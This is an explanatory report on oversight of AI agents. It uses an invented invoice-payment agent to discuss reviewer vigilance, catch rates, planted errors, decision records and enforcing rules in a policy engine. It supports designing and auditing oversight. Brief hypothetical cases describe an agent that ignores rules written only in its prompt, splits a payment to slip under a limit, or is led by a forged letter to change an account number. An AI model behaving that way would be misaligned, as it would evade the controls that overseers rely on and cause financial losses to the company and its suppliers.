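A monitor has to notice errors without an approval request to alert her. This requires vigilance, the ability to stay attentive when little happens. If the invented company makes 100 payments a day and 0.5% are wrong, there is only one error every two days, on average, for the clerk to notice. Monitoring also requires situation awareness, the ability to perceive and understand what is going on. To recognise a wrong payment to the packaging firm, the clerk needs to know what the firm usually charges and which account it uses. She picked this up when she paid the invoices herself.

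Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline. The operator is then least prepared to intervene when it matters most. She gets little practice from routine cases, and the cases that automation leaves to her are rare and difficult. The clerk might watch ordinary payments for months, then have only a few minutes to act when a fraudster imitates a supplier well enough to fool the agent.

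Hossain and colleagues cite two other studies, both from 2026, that point to related difficulties for people who oversee AI agents. Li and colleagues found that people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them. Tang and colleagues studied agents that operate ordinary on-screen interfaces. Human oversight helped people avoid manipulative designs, but it added to their mental load and caused attentional tunnelling, in which they concentrate on one thing and miss others.

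Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most extensive field data, based on millions of interactions with the company's models. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

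Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that people who stop approving actions also stop paying attention, but it does not show how many errors experienced users catch. In Anthropic's breakdown, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks on which the agent makes more mistakes, so they could interrupt more often while catching a smaller share of the errors.

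The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is too short to test vigilance much. The longest turns are more demanding, and the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, versus 67% for highly complex ones. People may therefore be least involved in the work that is hardest to follow, although Anthropic notes that its customers may review actions in ways it can't see.

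None of these studies provides a catch rate for monitoring that a company could compare with its catch rate for approval. The comparison needs similar errors, similarly trained people and the same agent in both modes. A company that wants to use the cost formula from the previous section will probably have to collect these figures itself.

### Does overseeing an agent weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that reliable oversight requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work, and that extended use of an agent weakens these abilities because people exercise them less when they hand over the work. Some users may never acquire them. An accounts clerk hired after the invoice agent was introduced might approve payments for years without learning to match an invoice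 to a purchase order.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often evaluate and retrain AI systems using people's reactions, including approvals. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may reward the agent for producing them. Reviewers would then have even less reason to look closely, and their approvals would become a worse guide to the agent's performance.

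Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not run an experiment. Much of their evidence comes from older automation and from other uses of AI. They cite studies in which people treated a chatbot's fluent style or its citations as signs of accuracy, and an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The evidence closest to agent oversight comes from experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such shortcuts can let errors through, but they don't show that the developers used to be better at finding errors. The lasting loss of skill from overseeing agents and the feedback loop are both inferences.

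Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They give good reasons to expect difficulty but do not measure how people's performance changes over time.

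Anthropic's results don't settle the question either. The drop from 17% to 5% occurred within sessions, so it could reflect tiredness or boredom that a break might cure. Experienced users interrupt more often, which may indicate better judgement, but without a count of missed errors it could also be consistent with a decline. A stronger test would be to follow the same overseers for a year, measure the share of errors they catch when rested, and compare them with colleagues who still do part of the work by hand.

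A company can take precautions before anyone runs that test. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly perform the underlying task without AI and rotate between tasks. The invented company could have each clerk process twenty invoices a week by hand. This takes some time, but the company keeps people who can pay suppliers if the agent fails.

### Override rate and response time

IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight and suggests two indicators. A low override rate, the share of all proposed actions that people reject or change, may signal rubber-stamping. A short response time may signal automation bias or review fatigue. Approval software can record both measures automatically.

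The override rate can't replace the catch rate, because it includes every rejected action, whether or not the action was wrong. Suppose four clerks each review 1,000 payments, five of which are wrong.

| Clerk | Wrong payments rejected | Correct payments rejected | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 5 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Ben | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 100% |
| Carla | 0 | 50 | 5% | 0% |
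| David | 3 | 0 | 0.3% | 60% |

Anna and Ben have the same override rate, but Ben catches all five wrong payments and Anna catches none. Carla also misses all five, although she appears to be the most vigilant. David stops three of them, even though his low override rate might suggest rubber-stamping.

If p is again the error rate and d the catch rate, and f is the share of correct actions that the reviewer rejects, then

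override rate = p·d + (1−p)·f.

When p is 0.5%, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% adds only half a percentage point to the override rate, while raising f from 1% to 2% adds about one point. When errors are rare, the override rate therefore mostly reflects how often people reject correct actions. A falling override rate is also hard to interpret, because reviewers may have become careless or the agent may have improved. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether disagreement declines as the agent's work becomes more complex, since that would be more suspicious than a decline on unchanged work.

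Response time has a similar weakness, because a faster decision can result from a better display. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the combined statement decided faster than people with the log and did not approve more unsafe requests. Mitchell and colleagues propose looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays constant, or that do not rise for more complex actions.

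Response time is most useful for ruling out a check that a reviewer claims to have made. If the clerk is supposed to phone the supplier before accepting a new bank account, an approval after four seconds shows that she didn't phone after the request arrived. If she took four minutes, she may have phoned or may have been doing something else.

IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find reviewers whose decisions differ markedly from the norm. This can identify a careless reviewer on a careful team. But if most of the team approves requests without reading them, the outlier may be the only reviewer who does read them.

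### Second reviews and planted errors

A second review of approved actions can find errors that the first reviewer missed. Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 payments in a month, ten of them wrong. The clerk reviewing them stops six of the wrong payments and approves the other 1,994 payments, including four wrong ones. A colleague then checks a random sample of 500 approved payments and finds one error. Scaling up to all 1,994 gives an estimate of about four missed errors, and so a catch rate of about 6 ÷ (6 + 4) = 60%.

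This estimate is fragile because it depends on the one error the colleague found. The estimated catch rate would have been 100% if he had found none and about 43% if he had found two. A company with few errors needs to combine samples from several months before it can draw much of a conclusion.

The colleague also needs better evidence than the clerk had, such as the supplier's own records, or the same forged invoice may fool them both. He should form his view before he sees her decision, so that the second review stays independent.

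Planted errors measure the catch rate more directly, since the organisation knows which actions are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. The invented company could insert payment requests with altered account numbers and set its payment system to discard any that the clerk approves. It should exclude these requests from her ordinary override rate, which they would otherwise inflate.

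The more errors the company plants, the more precisely it can measure the clerk's catch rate. If she catches 12 of 20, her measured rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%. The larger test would put her catch rate above the previous section's break-even rate of 38% for instant transfers and below the 78% for cancellable payments, provided that the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones.

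Planting many errors at once can also change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Adding 100 wrong requests to a month of 2,000 payments raises their share from 0.5% to about 5%, and the clerk may become more alert when she keeps finding them. Planting ten a month for ten months keeps the share at about 1%. If the company plants errors permanently, the extra alertness is a benefit, but it lasts only while the planting continues.

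A test of the monitor role has to measure whether the person responds in time. The company could add a simulated payment to the clerk's screen and record whether she notices it, how long she takes, and whether the pause and recall controls work. A suspicious payment that she notices at six o'clock does not count as caught if it could be cancelled only until five. The test should run during normal work, including lunch breaks and busy periods, since her performance at a quiet desk would be little evidence of how she performs during the rest of the day.

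Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data for performance reviews. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. A clerk who knows that her manager treats a low override rate as a sign of carelessness can raise hers by rejecting a few correct payments each week.

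## What should the record of the choice contain?

In the cost comparison for the invented invoice agent, a 60% catch rate could justify human-in-the-loop oversight for one kind of payment but not for another. Someone checking the choice therefore needs the catch rate, the kind of payment and the argument that connects them. There is no standard form for an assignment record that includes all three. The twelve fields below combine recent guidance on AI agents, which mostly covers risk and oversight, with older methods of recording design decisions, which mostly cover reasoning.

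### What the older methods contribute

In 1970 Kunz and Rittel proposed issue-based information systems (IBIS), a method for recording a group's deliberations. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1996) describes its parts. An issue is a question under debate, a position is a proposed answer, and arguments support or oppose each position. The resolution states which positions the group accepted. For the invoice agent, the issue might be how to check instant transfers. The positions could be "a clerk approves each one" and "a clerk watches them go out", with the clerks' wages as an argument against the first. An IBIS record includes the rejected positions and the objections to the accepted ones, which people tend to forget first.

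Several public bodies, including the United Nations and the West German parliament, tried IBIS between 1970 and 1980, but no project got past the pilot stage. By 1979, McCall, one of Fischer's co-authors, had identified two gaps. IBIS couldn't show that the answer to one question depended on the answer to another, and it left out questions that nobody debated. His own method, Procedural Hierarchy of Issues, includes undebated questions and links each issue to the other issues its answer influences. Both additions are useful in records about agents. A payment limit that an engineer typed in during a trial answers a question nobody debated. A clerk can rely on the account number on file only if someone has decided that the agent may not change it.

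MacLean and colleagues introduced Questions, Options and Criteria (QOC) in 1991. A QOC diagram places the options under a question and links each option to the criteria it meets or fails. The criteria for instant transfers might be stopping wrong payments, saving staff time and paying on the same day. Because the diagram links every option to the same criteria, a company can't easily praise approval for its safety and monitoring for its low cost without comparing the two on both safety and cost. The University of Cape Town's *MSc-IT Study Material* also notes that if someone later finds an apparently better solution, the diagram shows whether the designers had rejected it or never considered it.

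Michael Nygard coined the term "architecture decision record" in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) for a one- or two-page text file about a single software decision. Each record has a title and describes the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the bad ones. The team numbers the records, and when it reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. Nygard was concerned that newcomers who find a puzzling decision can only blindly accept it or blindly change it. His evidence that the format helps is slight. Six to ten developers had used the records over a few months, and all said they appreciated the context.

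Assurance cases come from safety engineering, where a company may have to convince a regulator that a plant or a railway signalling system is acceptably safe. An assurance case links a claim to evidence by an explicit argument and lists the argument's assumptions. In the invoice example, the claim could be that approval is worth its cost for instant transfers. The evidence is that clerks caught 60 of 100 planted errors. The argument is that approval is worth its cost if clerks catch more than 38% of errors, and one assumption is that the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones. Without the 38% threshold, a reader could not tell whether catching 60 of 100 is good enough.

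### Where each field comes from

Two newer sources also support the list. In *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) propose software for agents that help financial firms respond to security threats. The software assigns action classes to three tiers. The agent carries out the first alone, an analyst countersigns the second, and the third requires a named person's approval with a written justification. The design is detailed, but they have not yet tested it in operation. The EU's AI Act requires documentation for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what it must contain, including software versions, the assumptions behind key design choices, and signed and dated test reports.

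| Field | Question it answers | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Action class and boundary | Which actions does the decision cover? | Fatouros and colleagues; Dayos's ticket types in IMDA's framework |
| Versions | Which agent, model and tools did the company assess? | European Commission; Fatouros and colleagues |
| Oversight mode | Who must act, and when? | Fatouros and colleagues; Cognitect |
| Harms | What could a wrong action do, and to whom? | IMDA |
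| Reversibility and time limit | How long can someone undo the action, and how long can it wait? | IMDA; Fatouros and colleagues; Ghanem |
| Rejected alternatives | What else could the company have done? | Fischer and colleagues; University of Cape Town |
| Evidence | How often does the agent err, and how often do people notice? | European Commission, for test reports; assurance cases |
| Overseers | Can these people do this job? | IMDA |
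| Remaining risk | What loss does the company still expect, and who accepted it? | IMDA |
| Dissent | Who disagreed, and why? | Fischer and colleagues, for arguments against a position |
| Validity conditions | What must stay true for the reasons to hold? | European Commission, for assumptions; assurance cases |
| Review triggers and expiry date | When must someone decide again? | IMDA, for triggers |

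Most guidance on agents includes severity and reversibility, but the case for recording dissent comes mainly from older work on design. None of these sources recommends an expiry date, which is a safeguard in case a condition fails and nobody notices.

### Entries that define the decision

"Instant transfers to suppliers of up to £20,000" is a strong entry for the action class because payment software can check the type of transfer, the recipient and the amount. "Payments" is a weak entry, and "routine payments" is hardly better because someone still has to decide which payments are routine. The second tier in the design by Fatouros and colleagues includes actions of "medium impact", and the main agent has to judge which actions qualify. They propose to test whether its choices of tier match a set of labelled examples. This would show whether the agent follows the classification, but not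 whether the classification is right, so the company still needs to record its reasons for the tiers.

As a version entry, "the invoice agent" is weak because the name stays the same when the software changes. A strong entry lists the exact release of the agent, its model, its payment tool and the clerk's approval screen. The screen matters because changing the display can alter the catch rate, as the experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests. Sometimes the entry should also list the versions of reference documents. Cyber Sierra, a company in IMDA's framework, found that its agent for filling in security questionnaires made mistakes when its library held expired versions of the same document.

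A strong entry for the oversight mode includes more than the label "human-in-the-loop". It also includes who approves an action, what happens if nobody does, and which software blocks an unapproved action.

### Entries about harm and alternatives

A strong description of harm from a payment agent lists the ways a payment can go wrong, such as a forged account number, a wrong amount or a duplicate, with the cost of each and who bears it. If the agent underpays a small supplier, for example, the supplier may suffer more than the company does. An entry such as "Financial loss: high" is weak because it would fit almost any payment system.

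The record needs more than the word "reversible" to describe whether an action can be undone. In a worked example from Fatouros and colleagues, an agent suspects that an email requesting a €184,000 transfer is an impersonation, and recommends holding the payment. The example marks the hold as reversible because the firm can release the money later, but if the request was genuine, the client may by then have missed a deadline that nobody can restore. A strong entry would give the latest time at which the firm could release the payment and still avoid that harm.

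A typical entry for alternatives, "We considered HOTL but judged it too risky", is weak because it could appear in any record and no later fact could show it to be wrong. "HOTL would cost £9.20 per transfer, against £7.00" is stronger because a reviewer can recalculate it. The entry should also cover options other than the two modes, such as blocking payments to unknown accounts. If the company rejected an option only because its software could not support it, the record should say so, so that the next manager can reconsider the option when the software improves.

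### Entries about evidence and people

A strong entry gives the number of errors, the number of cases, the dates, the method, and the error rate at which the decision would change. A reviewer cannot check a claim such as "The agent is highly accurate and our staff are experienced." Suppose the company checks a random sample of 2,000 proposed transfers and finds ten errors. The measured error rate is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24% to 0.92%. At the clerks' measured catch rate, human approval of instant transfers saves more than it costs only if the agent gets more than 0.28% of them wrong. The evidence favours HITL but does not quite settle the matter, because the interval extends below 0.28%. A reviewer could not see this from a record that gave only the 0.5%.

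The entry on overseers has four parts: competence, authority, information and workload. A job title is weak evidence of competence. IMDA gives the example of people who use agents to write software but lack the expertise to judge the code. A list of the kinds of error the overseer has learned to recognise is better evidence. For instance, X0PA, the recruitment software company, trains recruiters to notice when its agents misread an unusual career path. A clerk who reviews payments has authority if she can reject one without asking a manager who wants it sent. Information means what she sees on the screen, not what she could find in another system if she had time. For workload, the entry should compare the hours available with the hours needed, which is the number of actions multiplied by the time each review takes. Without this calculation, an entry such as "Staff review all transfers" can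 hide the fact that staff don't have enough time to do so.

### Entries about acceptance and duration

IMDA advises organisations to decide whether they can tolerate the risk that remains after their precautions. A strong record of that decision gives an expected loss, rather than just "low", and names someone with the authority to accept it. If the entry names only a committee, it may be hard to find anyone who remembers accepting the loss. PwC Singapore, another company in the framework, makes a "use case owner" accountable for ensuring that human oversight of its report-writing agent is appropriate.

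"No objections" is weak evidence of agreement because, as Horner and Atwood observe in *Design Rationale*, people who disagree may stay silent to avoid seeming confrontational. A strong entry lists the people the company asked, including at least one reviewer, and gives any objection with the reply. The company doesn't have to resolve the objection before it decides, but if the objector turns out to be right, the entry will show where to look first.

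Validity conditions are facts that the reasons depend on, such as the number of transfers a day. Review triggers are events that make someone reconsider the decision. Each condition needs a trigger, because otherwise it can fail without anyone reconsidering the decision. Dayos will reconsider its ban on agents making certain high-risk changes as safeguards "improve and are validated in real environments". This policy is sensible, but it is a weak trigger because it doesn't specify when anyone must act. A measurable threshold would do that, as long as someone is responsible for measuring it.

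### Two completed records

The following records are invented. In them, the company's British office now makes 400 instant transfers a day. The costs come from the earlier comparison, in which the £3 for approval covers software, supervision and the clerk's time. The first record is for instant transfers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action class | Instant transfers to suppliers, up to £20,000 each, by the British office's invoice agent. Staff make larger transfers by hand. |
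| Versions | Agent 3.2; model release of 14 July 2026; payment tool 1.8; approval screen 2.1. |
| Mode | HITL. The payment system rejects any transfer without a clerk's approval. Unapproved transfers wait. |
| Harms | Payment to a fraudster, wrong amount, duplicate payment. Average loss: £2,000. |
| Reversibility and time limit | Final within seconds; the bank rarely recovers the money. Contracts require same-day payment. |
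| Rejected alternatives | HOTL: £9.20 per transfer, against £7.00. Cancellable payments: arrive a day late. Known accounts only: the payment system cannot enforce this until January. |
| Evidence | Agent: 10 errors in 2,000 sampled transfers, August 2026. Clerks caught 60 of 100 planted errors; break-even is 38%. Monitoring caught 4 of 40. Not measured: correct transfers rejected. |
| Overseers | Three accounts clerks who have paid suppliers by hand. Each can reject a transfer without a manager's consent and sees the invoice, purchase order and account on file. Workload: 400 transfers × 3 minutes = 20 hours a day, or 6 hours 40 minutes per clerk. |
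| Remaining risk | 0.8 missed errors a day, costing about £1,600. Helen Marsh, finance director, accepted this on 1 September 2026. |
| Dissent | Omar Aziz, clerk: three minutes is too short to phone a supplier. Marsh: clerks may hold doubtful transfers overnight, and the company will pay any late fee. |
| Validity conditions | Same versions; at most 140 transfers a day per clerk on duty; the agent cannot edit accounts on file. |
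| Review triggers | A condition fails; clerks miss more than 25 of the latest 50 planted errors; the January payment-system upgrade. |
| Expiry date | 28 February 2027. |

The workload entry deserves the closest look. A clerk who reviews for seven hours can handle 140 transfers, so three clerks can handle 420, only 20 more than the office makes. If one is ill, the other two can check 280, and 120 transfers have to wait. The two clerks could check all 400 by spending about two minutes on each, but the company would then be relying on faster reviews that it hasn't tested. Even when all three are at work, they do little except review, so the company should check whether they catch as many planted errors in the last hour as in the first.

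The remaining risk is also easier to judge as a daily total than from the £7.00 cost per transfer. Under HITL, missed errors cost £1,600 a day, or about £400,000 over 250 working days. HITL is the better of the two modes here, but this loss is large enough that the finance director may want to bring forward the payment-system upgrade.

The office also sends about 100 cancellable payments a day. Their record can be shorter because it takes some entries from the first.

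| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action class | Supplier payments of up to £20,000 that the company can cancel until 17:00. |
| Versions | Agent 3.2; model release of 14 July 2026; payment tool 1.8; monitoring screen 1.4. |
| Mode | HOTL. A fourth clerk checks the list and its alerts at noon and 16:00, and can cancel a payment or pause the agent. Payments prepared after 16:00 wait until morning. |
| Reversibility and time limit | Cancellable until 17:00; after that, the bank rarely recovers the money. These invoices can wait a day. |
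| Rejected alternative | HITL: £7.00 per payment, against £5.20. Clerks would have to catch over 78% of errors; they catch about 60%. |
| Evidence | Monitoring caught 20 of 40 simulated errors. |
| Overseer | The fourth clerk has also paid suppliers by hand, and sees each payment's invoice and the account on file. Workload: about 100 payments a day, in two 20-minute checks. |
| Remaining risk | About £500 a day. Helen Marsh accepted this on 1 September 2026. |
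| Dissent | None from the fourth clerk or Omar Aziz. |
| Validity conditions | Same versions; the bank still allows cancellation until 17:00; both daily checks take place; the agent cannot edit accounts on file. |
| Review triggers | A condition fails; the clerk misses more than 25 of the latest 40 simulated errors; the January payment-system upgrade. |
| Harms, agent's error rate and expiry date | As in version 1 of the instant-transfer record. |

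The last row refers to a particular version of the other record, rather than its current contents, so that a change to the instant transfers can't alter the reasons for the cancellable payments without anyone noticing.

### How finely to divide action classes

A class is too broad if different parts of it need different modes. If the British office had written one record for "supplier payments", it would have had to choose between spending too much on approving cancellable payments and losing too much on instant ones. A class can also be worth splitting if its parts need the same mode for different reasons. The clerk approves transfers to new suppliers mainly to guard against fraud, so she needs to verify the account. She approves a regular supplier's unusually large invoice mainly to guard against a wrong amount, so she needs the order history. If one record covered both, the company might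 give her a screen that doesn't suit either task.

The problem with very narrow classes is lack of evidence. By the earlier calculation, the company needs 598 correct payments in a row to rule out an error rate of 0.5% with 95% confidence. At 400 transfers a day, that would take a day and a half, but if the company divided the transfers into 20 equal classes, each would need 30 working days. The tests of the clerks would also be less precise, since 100 planted errors would leave only five per class. If a clerk catches three of the five, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%, which is too wide to help choose a mode.

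It is reasonable to classify actions first by tool and effect, then split a class only where the split would change the mode, the overseer or what the overseer checks. The boundary between classes should depend on something the software can read, such as an amount or whether the account is already on file. Otherwise an engineer or the agent will have to interpret it each time. Tencent's CodeBuddy, for example, has different default approval rules for reading files, editing them, running commands and making network requests. These classes are coarse, but the software can tell them apart. Tencent also lets a team tighten the rules for a project with access to live systems or secrets, so the team can account for context without classifying every possible command.

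People will also disagree about where a borderline action belongs. One inexpensive test is to have two employees each sort the same 50 past actions into the listed classes. If they often disagree, the boundaries between classes need rewriting before anyone relies on the reasons attached to them.

### When a sequence needs its own record

Actions that are acceptable separately can do harm together. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents a stock figure, so that orders in later steps are far too large or too small. In another IMDA example, a developer has permanently allowed CodeBuddy to fetch documentation from a website, and a later command fetches the same page and then writes an unexpected file. A rule that checked only the start of the command would allow the file to be written, because the fetch matches the permission.

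In the invoice example, suppose the agent may also update supplier details under HOTL, because the company can easily restore an old entry. A clerk approving an instant transfer compares the account number on the invoice with the one on file. If a forged letter persuades the agent to change the account on file, the two numbers will match and the transfer will look correct. The account change is reversible and a clerk approves the transfer, but together the two actions defeat the check that the approval depends on. The instant-transfer record therefore includes the condition that the agent cannot edit accounts on file. McCall found this kind of dependency missing from IBIS.

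Limits on individual actions create another loophole. An agent that may transfer up to £20,000 could pay a £30,000 invoice in two parts of £15,000, and both transfers would stay within the action class. The agent might do this without malice, because the payment tool rejected the full amount. The company can prevent this by applying the limit to the whole invoice, or to the total paid to one supplier in a day.

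A company can't write a record for every sequence of actions. Ten action classes give 100 ordered pairs and 1,000 sequences of three, most of them harmless. The company can narrow the search for harmful sequences with taint tracing, which IMDA recommends for mapping how untrusted data can move through a system. For the invoice agent, the company would trace which records, messages and payments the contents of a supplier's letter can influence.

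When the company finds a dangerous sequence, the best response is usually to break it, for example by removing the agent's permission to edit accounts. A sequence needs its own record when the company has to allow all the steps and their combined effect is worse than it assumed when it recorded each step separately. For instance, if the agent must be able to update account details, the company could create a class for "the first payment after a change of account". The record would require a clerk to phone the supplier before the payment, because that is her last chance to prevent the loss. She would have to use a number that she did not get from the letter.

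### Why people don't write down their reasons

Most software designers know that reasons are worth recording. *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale* (Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues, 2008) analysed answers from 81 people with an average of 17 years in the industry. Asked why they left reasons out, 60.5% cited a lack of time or budget, 42% a lack of standards and 29.6% a lack of suitable tools. Only 9.9% thought recording reasons was not useful. The participants were the researchers' contacts and people those contacts invited, mostly in Australasia and Asia, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. People interested in the subject may also have been more likely to answer.

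About 83% of the designers often documented the constraints on a design and 69% its benefits, but only 49% often documented the trade-offs between alternatives and 36% the design's weaknesses. Tang and colleagues suspect that designers prefer to present good news. If people who deploy agents have the same habit, an assignment record that offers only a blank page headed "Reasons" will mostly contain arguments for the chosen mode. With separate fields for rejected alternatives, remaining risk and dissent, readers can at least see when these have been left out.

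Writing the record takes effort, and the person who writes it seldom benefits. MIT CSAIL's *Design Rationale* notes that a designer already knows how and why the design works, so writing it down usually benefits someone else. Horner and Atwood make the same point and add that designers may fear later scrutiny. Helen Marsh has reason to hesitate before she signs an entry that accepts losses of £1,600 a day. A dated record can also protect her by showing what she knew and which alternatives she had, but only if the company judges her decision on those facts and not just on its outcome.

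The company should write a first version of the record before engineers start to configure the agent. Fischer and colleagues describe two university design classes in which students had to document their reasons while they designed a shopping centre. This went well until the students started to draw the buildings, after which it was practically impossible to get them to continue documenting. The same thing happened when students later documented another project. Engineers may be similarly reluctant to stop and explain each setting while they configure an agent. The company could also prevent anyone from enabling a new action class until its record exists.

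A short form addresses the complaint about time. Cognitect argues that nobody reads or updates large documents, but that small ones have a chance. *Architecture Decision Record* recommends a single page with links to any supporting material, and suggests that short decision records could be useful outside software architecture. In the instant-transfer record, for example, the evidence entry gives the results of the planted-error test in one line and could link to the full list of errors, the dates and the clerks' individual results. The link should go to a saved copy of the test report, because the figures on a live dashboard may differ from the ones the finance director saw.

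The form can also help the writer. When Marsh fills in the workload, she learns that one sick clerk will delay 120 transfers. The remaining-risk entry gives her a figure to cite when she asks for money to upgrade the payment system. MIT CSAIL observes that designers often enjoy explaining their work to one another, so a colleague could interview her for fifteen minutes and write the first draft.

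The writer of a short record has to guess what later readers will ask. Horner and Atwood cite a study by Karsenty in which design documents answered only 41% of people's questions about the reasons for a design. They also warn that shifting work from the writer to the reader can make a record too incomplete to use. A longer form wouldn't necessarily help, since the writer would be guessing about more things. Adding to the record when somebody asks a question it doesn't answer may work better. If an auditor asks why the limit is £20,000, the finance director can write a two-sentence reply, and the company can attach it to the record with the date, so that nobody mistakes it for part of the original reasoning.

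## How is the record connected to what the agent does?

An assignment record controls what an agent does only if an engineer turns the written decision into a rule that software applies to each action. Without that rule, a finance director can sign a record that puts instant transfers under human-in-the-loop oversight while the payment software keeps sending them without anyone's approval. The software also has to log which rule it applied, so that an auditor can start from a single payment and find both the rule in force at the time and the reasons for it.

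### From a written decision to an enforced rule

In the invented company's British office, the record for instant transfers requires a clerk to approve each one up to £20,000 and leaves larger transfers to staff. An engineer could turn that into a rule like this:

```
Rule R-12, version 3
Implements: assignment record A-7, version 1
Applies to: instant transfers by the British office's invoice agent
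Up to £20,000: hold until a clerk approves
Above £20,000: block
```

When the agent proposes a transfer, a separate program, often called a policy engine, checks the proposal against the rule before anything reaches the bank. The engine allows the transfer, holds it for approval or blocks it. If it holds the transfer, the clerk decides whether to approve it, and the software saves her decision as an approval record. The payment tool then sends the approved transfer and logs the bank's reply.

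For cancellable payments, the engine allows the payment immediately, and a clerk checks the list at noon and 16:00. The software should log when the clerk opens the list, which payments it shows and which the clerk cancels. Without those entries, the company has no evidence that anyone was monitoring.

The engineer can make mistakes when translating the record into a rule. "Up to £20,000" might become "under £20,000", or the rule might ignore the currency. A colleague can catch such errors by testing the rule with transfers of £20,000.00 and £20,000.01. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) also recommends first running a new rule in "flag-only" mode, in which the engine logs what it would have decided but does not act on it. The old rule therefore has to stay in force during the trial.

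The rule and the record need separate version numbers because either can change without the other. Engineers may rewrite the rule to read a new payment format without changing the reasons for it. It is more dangerous to raise the limit in the software without updating the record. The company can prevent this by making the engine reject any rule version that the record's owner has not approved. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner's account of agents in regulated finance, describes a similar control. An agent looked up the company's policies to decide which customers needed extra identity checks, and it could not use a new version of a policy until a person had approved it. The operators accepted the resulting delay in policy changes as a deliberate control.

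### Why the rule belongs outside the prompt

If a rule exists only in an agent's prompt, the agent may bypass it, which also makes the log weaker evidence. The log could record 400 requests and 400 approvals a day for months without showing whether the agent also acted without asking.

If the payment system enforces the rule, an auditor can check the record's claim that "the payment system rejects any transfer without a clerk's approval" by reading the rule and submitting a test transfer without an approval. This makes the record more credible. IMDA adds that safeguards in prompts tend to differ between users, whereas a company can define system-level safeguards once for everyone. If each employee writes their own agent's prompt, the same assignment record could therefore be correct for one employee's agent and wrong for another's.

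The location of the policy engine matters too. Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary if the agent decides when to consult the engine, and enforced if no action can run without passing through it. They acknowledge that when agents can write and run their own code, enforcement depends on the assumption that the engine detects everything the code does, which it may not. The invented company can justify this assumption fairly easily, because its invoice agent has no tool for running code and the bank accepts instructions only from the payment system.

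### Tracing one payment to its reasons

Suppose an auditor asks about a transfer of £6,350 that left the British office's account on 16 September 2026. The following entries are invented.

| Where the auditor looks | What it contains | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | £6,350 sent at 10:51; reference P-88214 | The bank |
| Action log | P-88214: agent 3.2 proposed £6,350 to the account ending 4417 at 10:42 | The agent's software |
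| Decision log | P-88214: held under rule R-12, version 3 | The policy engine |
| Approval record | P-88214: a named clerk approved £6,350 to the account ending 4417 at 10:51, using approval screen 2.1 | The payment system |
| Rule archive | R-12, version 3: implements assignment record A-7, version 1 | An engineer |
| Assignment record | A-7, version 1: HITL, with reasons; accepted on 1 September | The finance director |

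The payment number connects the first four entries, and the auditor can then use the rule number and version to find the reasons. If the decision log contained only "R-12", the auditor would probably open the current version of the rule, which might have a different limit. The auditor also needs to know which version applied that morning to interpret a missing approval record, which is normal under human-on-the-loop oversight but a breach under human-in-the-loop oversight.

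Several recent proposals include these links. The minimum event record in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) contains the policy's identifier and version and a reference to the previous record. The sample log entry for one tool call in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) adds a hash of the information behind the decision. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes. IMDA advises giving each agent its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. If the British and German offices' agents shared a login, the auditor could not tell which office's record covered the payment.

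*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes logging the approver's identity, the time and the prompt the approver saw. The approval should also cover the exact action. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, a separate authorisation server recorded a user's approval of the recipient and attachment before the agent sent it. For another, the agent's own chat window recorded a confirmation, but the server had no matching approval. The firm's policy requires an approval on the server for each recipient and attachment, so Zhao counts the second email as a breach, provided the server's log is complete.

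The same test applies to the £6,350 transfer. The clerk's approval should cover that amount and that account, and the payment system should reject the transfer if either changes afterwards. One of the sample rules from Kaptein and colleagues requires only that a human approval appear somewhere among the agent's steps before an external action, so as written, approval of one transfer could count for the next.

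### Three published designs

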